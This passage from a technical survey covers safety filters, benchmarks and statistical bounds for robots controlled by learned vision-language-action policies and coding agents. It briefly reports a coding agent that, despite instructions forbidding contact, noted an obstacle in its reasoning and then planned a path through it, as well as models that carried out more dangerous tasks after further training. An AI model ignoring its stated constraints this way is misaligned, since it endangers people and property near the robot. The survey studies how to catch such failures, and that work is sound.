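Finding ε is harder. A laser scanner comes with a data sheet, but a neural network that estimates distance from camera images does not. Dean and colleagues relate the network's worst-case error to how densely the training data cover the possible states. Suppose the error is 1 cm at a position in the training data and can grow by at most 10 cm for each meter the robot moves away. At 10 cm from that position, the error is at most 2 cm. The argument needs a reliable limit on how fast the error grows, and it assumes that the image depends only on the robot's position. That assumption fails if someone hangs a mirror on the wall, because the camera's images no longer match the training images taken from the same positions.

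An engineer may have to estimate ε from tests. Suppose the network's error stays within 2 cm in 99.9% of test images. The theorem guarantees safety only while the error stays within 2 cm, and at 30 images per second, the error would exceed that limit once every 33 seconds on average. Isolated errors may do little harm, because a robot moving at 0.2 m/s covers only 7 mm between images. But errors often occur in consecutive images. A glass door, for example, can cause a large error in every image, and the robot may then drive into it without the filter detecting a problem.

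The probability of a collision is at most the probability that the error exceeds ε at some point during the run. To keep that probability below 1% over an hour without assuming anything about how errors cluster, the engineer would need the error to exceed ε in no more than about one in 11 million images. The guarantee for the whole robot is now a statistical bound that depends on the camera tests.

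Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, likewise note that guarantees against bounded errors depend on the bound being correct. They are more concerned with hazards that the robot fails to detect. A 2 cm margin does not protect the robot from a hazard that isn't on its map.

### Harm with no agreed formula

Even with better sensors, a robot could meet every specification described so far and still expose someone to injury. Suppose a robot arm holds out a kitchen knife to someone, blade first. It moves slowly, keeps every joint within its limits and stops before contact, but the person then reaches out and takes hold of the blade.

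An engineer could add a rule that the blade must point away from the person. The next accident might involve scissors, a hot pan or a full cup of coffee held over a child. Each rule is fairly easy to write once someone thinks of it, but nobody has a formula that covers every case. Researchers call these harms semantic because they depend on what objects are and what people use them for, as well as where they are.

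One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", a requirement they don't translate into mathematics. They acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases, and that a simpler substitute can fail once a system optimizes for it. For instance, a robot could satisfy the rule about the blade by leaving the knife on a chair.

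Ammann answers that a specification doesn't have to capture all human preferences and can simply forbid certain states in a particular setting. This works for the knife if someone has included it in the forbidden states. Omohundro says that when nobody can tell what is safe, developers should be very conservative and not expose people to the system. A home robot that followed this advice might have to avoid most of the kitchen. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that any specification of an ambiguous concept like "harm" is necessarily incomplete, and proposes physical limits that don't depend on software. A weak motor, for example, would prevent crushing injuries, but it wouldn't stop the robot from holding out a knife the wrong way.

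### Testing for semantic safety

Without a formula, researchers collect examples of dangerous situations and test how models handle them. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large set of such examples in text and images, and evaluated several widely used AI models on it. It also tested "constitutions", written rules that a model must follow. The researchers had AI models generate rules from examples of undesirable situations rather than start from abstract laws like those in Isaac Asimov's stories. An automatic process then amended the rules, partly by inventing difficult cases for them. The amendments could bring both generated and human-written constitutions closer to the desired answers, and tended to make the rules more general. On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI model interprets is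 a level 2 specification out of 7.

A model that can recognize a dangerous instruction may still carry it out when it controls a robot. *HazardArena* (2026) tests VLA models on pairs of scenarios that require similar movements, one safe and one dangerous. Putting a metal bowl in a cupboard and putting it in a microwave would be such a pair. The pairing matters because a robot can appear safe when it is just too clumsy to complete the dangerous task. The benchmark also records how far the robot gets with a dangerous task, so an attempt that fails at the last moment still counts against it.

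The main result was that further training on safe tasks alone made the models better at those tasks but also made them carry out more of the matching dangerous ones, so success rates alone are a poor guide to safety. One remedy is to have a separate vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, check the scene before the robot acts, but the robot will then miss the dangers that model misses. Another remedy, training the robot to refuse dangerous tasks, led it to react to superficial patterns. The same trends appeared on a real Franka arm.

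*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) covers physical and semantic safety in simulation. Its software generates many variations of dangerous scenes, along with collision-free demonstrations for training. More varied training data made the models safer, but they still chose poor paths and misjudged what was dangerous. Doing tasks robustly and following safety rules strictly were different skills. The benchmark cannot fully reproduce real contact forces, hardware delays or unpredictable people, and its training data contain only safe demonstrations.

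### CORE

Ravichandran and colleagues try to combine learned judgment with a filter that has provable guarantees. Their three-step system, CORE, is for mobile robots that enter a place without a map or a list of its hazards.

First, a VLM looks at the camera image and writes rules about where the robot may go. It can use four terms: ON, NEAR, AROUND and BETWEEN. For example, it might label AROUND(wet_floor_sign) unsafe, or forbid the space BETWEEN traffic cones in a line. Second, another network finds the named objects in the image, and the software marks the corresponding areas on a grid of 20 cm cells. A cell counts as safe if at least half of the points observed in it were safe. Third, a barrier-function filter keeps the robot inside the safe area.

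The researchers tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and residential area. In half of the 60 runs, the robot's planner directed it somewhere it shouldn't go, such as past a line of cones. In the other half, the plan was safe and the filter was supposed to leave it unchanged. They compared CORE with a version that received the correct rules in advance, a version whose rules a language model had written without seeing the place, and a filter that only avoided obstacles.

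| Filter | Safe runs completed | Unsafe runs prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules given in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written without seeing the place | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% |

The rules written in advance caught only obvious cases such as prominent warning signs. This is some evidence that a fixed specification works poorly in unfamiliar places, although a human expert might have written better rules.

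On a real Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, CORE correctly handled 86.6% of the 15 safe runs and 86.6% of the 15 unsafe runs. Most of the failures occurred because it put a hazard in the wrong place or misidentified an object. The researchers did not attribute any failure, in simulation or on the real robot, to the barrier function. The failures came from the rules and from locating them in the world, which is where Hatfield-Dodds said the difficulty would move. The filter was still far more useful with imperfect rules than with obstacle avoidance alone.

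CORE also has a probabilistic guarantee. The VLM takes about 4.1 seconds per image and, in a test on 100 images, identified unsafe areas correctly in 85% of cases. If a robot starts with 4 m of safe ground ahead and moves at 0.25 m/s, the VLM can finish processing three images before the robot has crossed that ground. If the VLM's mistakes were independent, it would miss a hazard all three times in only 0.3% of cases. If it always repeated its mistakes, the figure would be 15%. The actual figure is probably between these, so Ravichandran and colleagues use a cautious estimate of the detection rate and set aside part of the permitted risk, γ, for places where the VLM cannot recognize the hazard.

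Their proof follows the quantity c/(r + ℓ), where r is the distance to the nearest undetected hazard and c and ℓ are positive constants. This quantity rises as the robot approaches the hazard and equals c/ℓ on arrival. The robot must collect enough images to keep the expected value at or below (δ − γ)·c/ℓ. Ville's inequality, a theorem about random quantities that are not expected to grow, then limits the chance of ever reaching c/ℓ to δ − γ. Adding γ back gives a total risk of at most δ, so with δ = 0.1, at least 90% of trips are safe.

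Ravichandran and colleagues state that this figure depends on their calibration of the detection rate, which used images from their own experimental setup. They regard the 93.3% in simulation (28 of 30 runs) as confirmation, but a filter that worked only 85% of the time would do at least that well in about 15% of such experiments. The proof also assumes the robot can stop instantly, which is reasonable for a slow robot but not for a fast one.

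CORE could not prevent the accident with the knife, because its state consists of the robot's position and heading, and its four terms describe places. Covering the handover would require adding the orientation of the object in the gripper to the state and a new term for pointing that object at a person. The VLM would also have to recognize when that term applies.

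## Experiments that put a safety filter on a learned policy

CORE's barrier function kept a mobile robot out of marked areas of floor, but most experiments with filters on learned policies use robot arms. A VLA model controls the arm as it reaches across a cluttered table, and the filter has to keep the arm from hitting things. Some researchers prove that their filter prevents collisions and then count the collisions that still occur, so the theorem and the measurement concern the same robot.

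### AEGIS

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a safety filter for existing VLA models. AEGIS uses a VLM to identify, from the instruction and a camera image, the one object the robot is most likely to hit, such as a red milk carton. A detection network locates that object in the image. Two depth cameras supply points on its surface, and the software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid, with half-axes of 6, 11 and 12 cm, encloses the end-effector, the gripper assembly at the end of the arm.

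The software also maintains a plane that touches the end-effector's ellipsoid. The barrier function h is the distance from this plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid, so a positive h means the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The filter applies the barrier condition, here dh/dt ≥ −10h, to the model's command twenty times a second.

The theorem states that the end-effector will not collide with the obstacle if the system identifies the obstacle correctly, processes the points accurately, and fits ellipsoids that fully enclose both objects. The proof is that the barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart, and objects inside separate ellipsoids cannot touch.

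To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a benchmark based on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. They added a household object as an obstacle to 16 tasks, either next to the target (Level I) or in the arm's path (Level II). This gives 32 scenarios, each with 50 random arrangements, for 1,600 episodes. The collision avoidance rate is the share of episodes with no collision, and the benchmark's code records a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm. The VLA model was Physical Intelligence's π0.5. In one set of runs the gripper could move but not rotate, and in the other it could do both.

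| Permitted motion | Collisions avoided, no filter | Collisions avoided, AEGIS | Task success, no filter | Task success, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Translation and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot more successful as well as safer, because the unfiltered robot often knocked over an obstacle that then hid or blocked the object it needed. Success fell only on the suite of long tasks with full motion, from 54.3% to 46.3%.

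### Why a proven filter still had collisions

With full motion, 31.1% of the filtered episodes contained a collision. Unless the proof or the code is wrong, in each of these episodes one of the theorem's assumptions failed or the collision was of a kind the theorem doesn't cover.

Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to perception and see no fault in the control logic. The VLM sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector put it in the wrong place. To remove stray measurements, the software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the center of the cloud, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The filter protects only the end-effector, so the forearm or elbow could hit something without contradicting the theorem.

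Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, independently re-ran AEGIS from its public code with a different VLM and found collisions in 30.75% of the 1,600 episodes, almost exactly the original figure. Agarwal then extended the design with five ellipsoids that cover the gripper, wrist and forearm, and tested versions that received the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator.

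| Parts of the arm protected | Collisions, obstacle measured by cameras | Collisions, exact obstacle data |
|---|---|---|
| End-effector | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

When the filter protected only the end-effector, giving it perfect knowledge of the obstacle eliminated less than a third of its collisions. With perfect knowledge and more of the arm protected, 14.4% of episodes still had a collision, so perception errors cannot explain all the collisions.

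Agarwal lists further conditions of the theorem that the robot doesn't meet. The proof assumes the filter acts continuously, but each command stays in force until the next one. The filter predicts how the wrist and forearm will move with the gripper, but the arm's controller may move the joints differently. The filter doesn't protect the elbow or upper arm. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the software executes the VLA model's original command, leaving the robot unfiltered in what may be the most dangerous situations. Agarwal therefore treats the reduction in collisions as an empirical result. AEGIS also relies on continuous control and on a gripper that moves exactly as commanded, although its theorem doesn't list these as assumptions.

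Some of the remaining collisions are due to the definition, which counts a collision when an obstacle moves by 1 mm. This can happen without the robot touching the obstacle, for example if the robot pushes another object against it. In Agarwal's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in 48% of the filtered episodes that counted as collisions, compared with 82% of the unfiltered ones. The filtered collisions were also milder. In the static scenes, a collision typically moved the obstacle 148 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm with the larger filter.

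### Filtering the whole arm with Poisson safety functions

*VLPSA* protects the whole arm and anything the gripper is holding. It also drops the ellipsoids, which fit many objects badly. For instance, an ellipsoid around an open basket covers the empty space inside, where the robot may need to put something.

VLPSA instead computes one barrier function for all obstacles at once, whatever their shape. A Poisson safety function h is the solution of Poisson's equation in the free space around the obstacles:

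∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0 in free space and h = 0 on every obstacle's surface

The same equation describes the temperature in a room that is heated evenly throughout while every surface stays at 0 degrees. The air is warmer than 0 degrees, and its temperature falls smoothly to 0 at each surface. Similarly, h is positive in free space and zero at the edge of each obstacle.

We can solve the Poisson equation by hand in one dimension. Between two walls 1 m apart, with f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance to the left wall in meters. At x = 0.1, h is 0.09 and its slope is 0.8. A robot moving towards the left wall at speed u reduces h at a rate of 0.8u, so the barrier condition with α = 2 per second permits at most 2 × 0.09/0.8 = 0.225 m/s. If h were the distance to the nearest wall, the limit would be 0.2 m/s. Unlike the Poisson solution, that distance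 has a corner halfway between the walls, where its slope is undefined.

The robot solves the equation on a three-dimensional grid that marks which cells are occupied, and solves it again as the scene changes. Fine grids are slow to update, and one with 1 cm cells covering a cube 2.4 m on each side took 262 ms. VLPSA cut the time to 8.5 ms by using 3 cm cells for the whole workspace and 1 cm cells only around the task. At each point, VLPSA uses the larger of the two grids' values of h, because the fine solution falls to zero at the edge of its window even if nothing is there.

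The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points on the arm's surface. It also enlarges every obstacle by the spacing between these points, so that the parts of the arm between them can't touch anything. When the gripper picks up an object, the filter adds points around it. The guarantee then covers the object too, provided that it doesn't shift in the gripper, that the map includes every part of every obstacle, and that the arm follows the filtered speeds closely enough.

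The VLPSA paper compares its filter with AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, re-running AEGIS under a different protocol from the original. Both filters ran 100 times a second and received the obstacle's true identity, which ruled out misidentification by a VLM. A collision counted only if the visible shapes overlapped or if the obstacle moved without any recorded contact. These changes explain why the AEGIS figures differ from those first reported.

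| Filter | Collisions avoided | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| AEGIS | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without held-object protection | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

Most of VLPSA's advantage in avoiding collisions came from protecting the held object. Without those points it was only slightly better than AEGIS.

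The developers say that a filter with complete knowledge of its surroundings should have had no collisions, and give three reasons for the remaining 8.8%. The cameras never saw some obstacles. Some objects slipped in the gripper, so the added points no longer covered them. Finally, the simulator, MuJoCo, calculates contact with simplified shapes that can extend beyond the visible object, so the arm can hit an invisible edge where the filter registers free space. The contact forces then push the arm away from its commanded speed, which breaks the tracking assumption, and the arm may swing into the visible object.

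The definition of a collision helps VLPSA more than the unfiltered model. A real overlap occurred in 89% of the unfiltered model's recorded collisions, but in only 41% of VLPSA's. The paper reports that every statistically clear difference between the methods also holds under the original 1 mm rule.

### What the extra safety cost

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as AEGIS but completed fewer tasks, and the two had about the same rate of collision-free success. Most of the additional collision-free episodes with VLPSA were therefore ones in which the robot failed its task. Subtracting collision-free successes from all collision-free episodes gives the share with neither a collision nor a completed task, which was 18.6% of episodes with AEGIS and 39.1% with VLPSA.

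The averages also hide large differences between suites. VLPSA had the higher rate of collision-free success on the long tasks (50.2%, against 26.0% for AEGIS), but AEGIS had the higher rate on the tasks that vary the target object (55.0%, against 38.2% for VLPSA). Which filter is better depends on the task and on how serious a collision would be.

In many of VLPSA's failures, the VLA model left its usual path and then tried to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. In others, the robot needed to take a long detour, which neither the filter nor the model planned.

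VLPSA also ran on a real Franka FR3 arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl. The arm worked in clutter without hitting anything, and in another run it placed the banana twice while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The paper gives no trial counts, so these runs show that the system can work on hardware but not how often it does. In the paper's plots, h stayed positive throughout, but the robot computes h from its own map, so an obstacle missing from the map would not lower it.

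### How a filter leads a policy into unfamiliar situations

A VLA model learns from demonstrations and is reliable only in similar situations. Suppose every demonstration moves a sponge straight across a table at a height of 10 cm. If a box is in the way, the filter may push the gripper up to 30 cm. The wrist camera now shows the table from a height that never occurred in training, and the model may output a poor command. The filter makes that command safe, but the corrected command may move the arm to an even less familiar position. Hu and colleagues saw this with AEGIS, where the robot sometimes cleared the obstacle but ended up unusually high and never resumed the task.

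This is a distribution shift that the filter itself causes. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect on a real Franka arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle blocking the direct path in every run. The study used two VLA models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, with a filter modeled on AEGIS. Each version of a model trained on 200 demonstrations per task. One version used only ordinary demonstrations, in which the arm took the direct path and no obstacle blocked it. The other versions kept 50 of these and replaced the rest with either varied paths on a clear table or detours around obstacles. Each version ran 20 times per task.

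| Model and task | No filter, ordinary data | Filter, ordinary data | Filter, varied paths | Filter, detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The table shows task success. The arm hit the obstacle in every run without the filter, including the successful ones, and never hit it with the filter. But with the filter, π0.5 succeeded only once in 20 runs on each task. Training on varied demonstrations restored most of the lost performance and often exceeded the original level, with the same amount of data. Training on one task also helped with another. π0.5 closed the drawer safely in 65% of runs when half of its training data was detours with the sponge and the other half was ordinary drawer demonstrations.

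The policy still needed the filter after training on better data. On the sponge task with familiar obstacles, π0.5 without a filter avoided collisions in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Huang and colleagues support their method with a small theorem. Let p₀ be the distribution of states in the ordinary demonstrations, p_S the distribution that the filtered robot encounters, and p_ν the distribution in the new demonstrations. If p_ν is closer to p_S than p₀ is, then a mixture of old and new demonstrations is also closer:

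TV((1 − β)p₀ + βp_ν, p_S) < TV(p₀, p_S)

Here β is the share of new demonstrations, and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much two distributions differ. The result follows from the triangle inequality. It is weaker evidence than the measured success rates because it concerns which states the data cover and doesn't guarantee that the robot succeeds in them. It also treats p_S as fixed, although a retrained model will move differently and so trigger the filter in different places.

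A different remedy is to keep the robot on the path that the policy planned. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) proposes a filter that only brakes along that path, as Thumm and Althoff's shield does. This works well if the obstacle is a person who will soon walk on, but as Huang and colleagues point out, the robot will wait forever in front of a box on the table. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adds guidance that leads the arm back to its task after a detour, and reports better avoidance and task success than AEGIS on SafeLIBERO.

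A filter that can predict far enough ahead may reduce task success only slightly. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested one that used an exact simulator to predict the results of actions. Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, it raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points, and the largest change in task success was a fall from 88% to 83%. Even this filter made a few episodes unsafe that had been safe without it. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so these figures show how much a filter could help if its predictions were good, rather than what a robot can do today.

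### Obstacles that move

AEGIS measures its obstacle once, at the start, because a VLM is too slow to run at every step. *Your Model Already Knows* describes KNOWS, a filter that gets some of the same information from the VLA model itself. Such models contain many attention heads, which weight parts of the image by relevance. In π0.5, one of these heads gives most weight to the object the robot is about to pick up or the place where it will put the object down. Reading this head takes 0.8 ms. KNOWS treats that object or place as the target and everything else as an obstacle, and a separate network tracks where the objects are.

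The researchers added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with an AEGIS-like filter that received the obstacle's true position at the start but never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, the shares of episodes with a collision were:

| Filter | Static obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% |
| True position at the start, no updates | 21% | 71% |
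| KNOWS | 27% | 27% |

An exact position was almost useless once it was out of date. KNOWS did slightly worse than the other filter when nothing moved, but its collision rate stayed the same when something did. It protects only the end-effector, and the paper describes its barrier as a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

Agarwal's filter updates the obstacle's position by following small image features from frame to frame. Across six conditions, five of them with a moving obstacle, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6% to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. It finished the task without a collision in 50.4% of runs, against 44.9% for AEGIS, but this difference was not statistically significant. Agarwal also reports runs on a small real arm, the SO-101, in which someone carried an obstacle across the arm's path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and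 11 of 16 without it. It finished the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without it.

### Coding agents that check their route

A filter that corrects one command at a time cannot choose a better route. *SAFEHARNESS* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) uses a coding agent, a language model that controls the robot by writing and running programs. The agent proposes a route as a series of waypoints. A separate program rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it, and the agent must then plan again. If the obstacle is next to the target, the agent must approach from the far side. A VLA model takes over for the last 3 cm.

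With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as the language model, this system avoided collisions in 91.9% of 320 SafeLIBERO episodes and completed 81.2% of the tasks. Without the checks, the same agent avoided collisions in 34.4% of episodes, although its instructions prohibited touching the obstacle. It often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning and then planned a path through it. In scenes with the obstacle next to the target, giving this agent stored skills from earlier tasks raised task success from 36.9% to 56.9% but lowered collision avoidance from 50.6% to 19.4%, because it repeated movements it had learned without obstacles.

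Xu and colleagues say that a checked route has only a limited guarantee, since the program tests for one kind of problem in an approximately measured scene. Their avoidance rate is about the same as that of VLPSA, which has a theorem. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues used the 1 mm rule and ran ten episodes per scenario instead of 50. Still, a high measured rate is possible without a proof. VLPSA's theorem adds a set of written assumptions that an engineer can test.

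The system avoided collisions in 33 of 40 runs on a real arm, with two obstacles in each scene and GPT-5.5 as the language model. The same agent without the checks avoided collisions in 18 runs, and π0.5 on its own did so in 7.

### Hazards without a shape

The filters described so far prevent collisions, but not other hazards, such as a bag spilling its contents. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced latent safety filters for such hazards. A neural network, the world model, learns from recorded robot data to compress each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how an action will change that state. A classifier learns from human-labeled examples which latent states count as failures. The software then approximates the Hamilton-Jacobi calculation in this latent space to find states from which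 the robot can no longer avoid a failure. On a Franka arm, the researchers used the filter to prevent the robot from spilling contents or toppling objects.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability gives a guarantee when the model and the solution are exact. Here one network learned the model from data, another learned to recognize failure, and the solution is approximate, so no theorem covers the robot's actual behavior. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested filters whose safety constraint is written as a sentence, using 50 scenes per task. On the two collision-avoidance tasks, the filters reduced collisions, but 46% to 72% of episodes still had a collision when the input was camera images.

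### What simulation leaves out

Nearly all the large numbers in these studies come from simulation, where thousands of episodes can be run and repeated. SafeLIBERO, like *LIBERO-Safety*, cannot fully reproduce real contact or human behavior. Its obstacles are items such as mugs, books and milk cartons, so its collision rates don't measure the risk to a person. Its depth images also lack the noise of a real sensor. Some tests remove perception altogether. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), for example, takes obstacle positions directly from the simulator to test the control method alone.

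VLPSA's hardware setup shows the sensing problems that a real robot adds. Its cameras and laser scanners also detect the arm, so the software deletes every measurement close to the arm's surface to keep the robot from trying to avoid itself. An obstacle that starts that close to the arm would be missing from the map. The software also clears the map around the object the robot is supposed to pick up, so a hand reaching for that object would presumably disappear too. Fast obstacles appear on the map late, and avoiding them may require the arm to move faster than it can.

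Simulation can also make a filter look worse than it is. In simulation, VLPSA's arm sometimes hit invisible edges that no real object has. The filter that Huang and colleagues modeled on AEGIS had no collisions in 240 real runs with familiar obstacles, whereas AEGIS itself had collisions in almost a third of its simulated episodes. But the real scenes were probably easier, with two tasks and a single obstacle in a known kind of place.

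## Success rates, trial counts and fleet records

The filter that Huang and colleagues tested on a real arm had no collisions in 240 runs with familiar obstacles. At 95% confidence, the collision rate under the same conditions is at most about 1.2%. An engineer can calculate this limit from the number of collision-free runs alone, without knowing how the filter works.

### Records without a failure

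Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

A robot that succeeds in 20 of 20 trials has shown only that its success rate is above about 86%. If a team tested 20 policies that each succeed 86% of the time, it should expect about one of them to succeed in all 20 of its trials. None of the filters tested on SafeLIBERO avoided every collision, but if one had, 1,600 episodes without a collision would have shown only that its collision rate was below about 0.19%.

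The same rule applies to hours of operation. To support a claim of fewer than one failure per million hours, a robot needs 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years of continuous operation. A thousand robots working eight hours a day would take about a year. If one failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours. The aircraft threshold that He and colleagues cite, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, would require 3 billion hours without a failure.

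These figures assume that each trial is an independent sample of the conditions in which the robot will work. SafeLIBERO's episodes are 50 random arrangements of each of 32 scenarios, so they are much better evidence about new arrangements than about new scenarios. If the 32 scenarios were a random sample from a wider class, and a robot had no collisions in any of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of scenarios in that class where it would collide would be 1 − 0.05^(1/32), or about 9%.

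### Records with some failures

If the robot fails k times, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the rate at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% probability. This is the Clopper-Pearson method. An arm that completes its task in 95 of 100 trials has a success rate of at least 89.8% at 95% confidence.

Tests of VLA models on real robots are often smaller than that. The table lists four results from Huang and colleagues' experiments and adds two-sided 95% intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

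| Policy and task on a real arm | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge, no filter | 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| π0.5, drawer, no filter | 9 of 20 | 23% to 68% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer, no filter | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| π0.5, drawer, filter and detour training | 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |

Twenty runs are enough to show that detour training and the filter together made π0.5 better at closing the drawer, but they give little indication of whether the resulting policy succeeds in seven runs out of ten or nearly always. The success rates and their intervals apply only under the conditions of the trials.

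### Comparing two policies

Confirming a small difference between policies takes many trials. In the same experiments, π0.5 with the filter put the sponge in the basket in 65% of runs after training on varied paths and in 75% after training on detours. If those were the true rates, a standard test would need about 330 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Many teams would rather stop testing as soon as one policy is clearly ahead. This is risky with a standard statistical test, because each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a real difference. If a team checks five times at equal intervals and stops at the first result that passes the usual 5% test, it will wrongly declare a winner between two equally good policies about 14% of the time.

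A sequential test accounts for repeated checks. In one simple version, the team runs both policies on every scene, in random order, and ignores scenes where both succeed or both fail. If the policies are equally good, the new one should win half of the remaining scenes. The team starts a score at 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the new policy wins and by 0.5 when it loses. With equally good policies, the average factor is 1, so the score is not expected to grow. Ville's inequality, which CORE's proof also uses, implies that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The team can check after every scene and stop once the score reaches 20, for example after eight wins and no losses or eleven wins and two losses.

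The test assumes that each scene is a new draw and that neither policy changes during testing. Running both policies on the same scene keeps the comparison fair even if the light fades during the afternoon. If engineers retrain the new policy halfway through, the score has to restart at 1 because the earlier wins came from a different policy.

### Bounds from simulated runs

Simulation makes it practical to run thousands of trials. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, turn simulated runs into bounds that hold for any policy on any robot. They reduce each run to a single number, such as the highest contact force during the run. The bounds depend only on the number of runs and the permitted error rate, so a humanoid with dozens of joints needs no more runs than a wheeled cart.

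The method bounds the failure rate much as Clopper-Pearson does. For a quantity that should stay low, such as force, it also bounds the average, the level that a chosen share of runs stays below, and the average over the worst runs. Suppose an engineer wants a force limit that at least 95% of future runs will stay within. If F is the true 95th percentile, the chance that 59 runs all stay below F is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So with 95% confidence, the highest force in 59 runs is at least F, and the engineer can use that force as the limit.

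Choosing the best of several policies weakens these bounds. If a team computes a 95% bound for each of 20 policies from separate runs, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64%, and the policy that looks best is more likely than the others to have been lucky. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the policies. With no failures in 100 runs, this raises the upper bound on the chosen policy's failure rate from about 3% to about 6%. Vincent and colleagues show why a correction is needed, using a simulated robot hand that manipulates an egg of uncertain mass and friction, and note that some earlier work omitted it.

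The method assumes that the runs are independent and that the simulator exactly matches the randomness of the real world. Using real trials instead of the simulator removes the second assumption but is more expensive. Vincent and colleagues also calculate how much confidence is lost when simulation and reality differ, and how to widen the bounds to tolerate a chosen difference, which has to be justified with evidence about the real robot. If the total variation distance between simulated and real runs is at most 0.02, the real failure rate can be up to 2 percentage points higher than the simulated one. A bound of 0.19% from 1,600 simulated episodes then becomes 2.19%, and more simulation cannot bring it below 2%.

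### New environments

A robot that learns in 1,000 simulated rooms will probably do better in those rooms than in a new one, so the formulas above cannot be applied directly to its training failures. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") account for this difference. Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton has applied them to robot control since 2018.

The engineer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies, before training begins. Training on N rooms changes it to another distribution, P, and the robot draws its policy from P. With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate in new rooms is at most

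training failure rate + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)]

The term KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training moved the distribution. It is large if training fitted the policy closely to the training rooms, which weakens the bound. Suppose the robot fails in 5% of 1,000 training rooms and the KL term is 10. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the failure rate in new rooms is 14.3%. With 10,000 training rooms and the same failure rate and KL term, it is 8.0%.

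Testing the finished policy in new rooms gives a tighter bound on its failure rate. With 50 failures in 1,000 such rooms, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is about 6.3%. PAC-Bayes is more useful when rooms are scarce, because its guarantee holds even if every room goes into training. Training can also aim to lower the PAC-Bayes bound, which favors policies that are likely to work in new rooms.

Both calculations assume that new rooms come from the same distribution as the old ones. If the training rooms were offices and the robot goes to a hospital ward with curtains and drip stands, neither bound applies. A new gripper also invalidates both bounds, because the failure rate in the formula was measured with the old one.

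### Predicting where people will go

Thumm and Althoff's shield is designed for a person who may walk in any direction at up to 2 m/s. A robot could keep moving more often if it predicted people's paths, but it would then need a limit on how wrong the predictions can be. Conformal prediction calculates that limit from a set of past errors.

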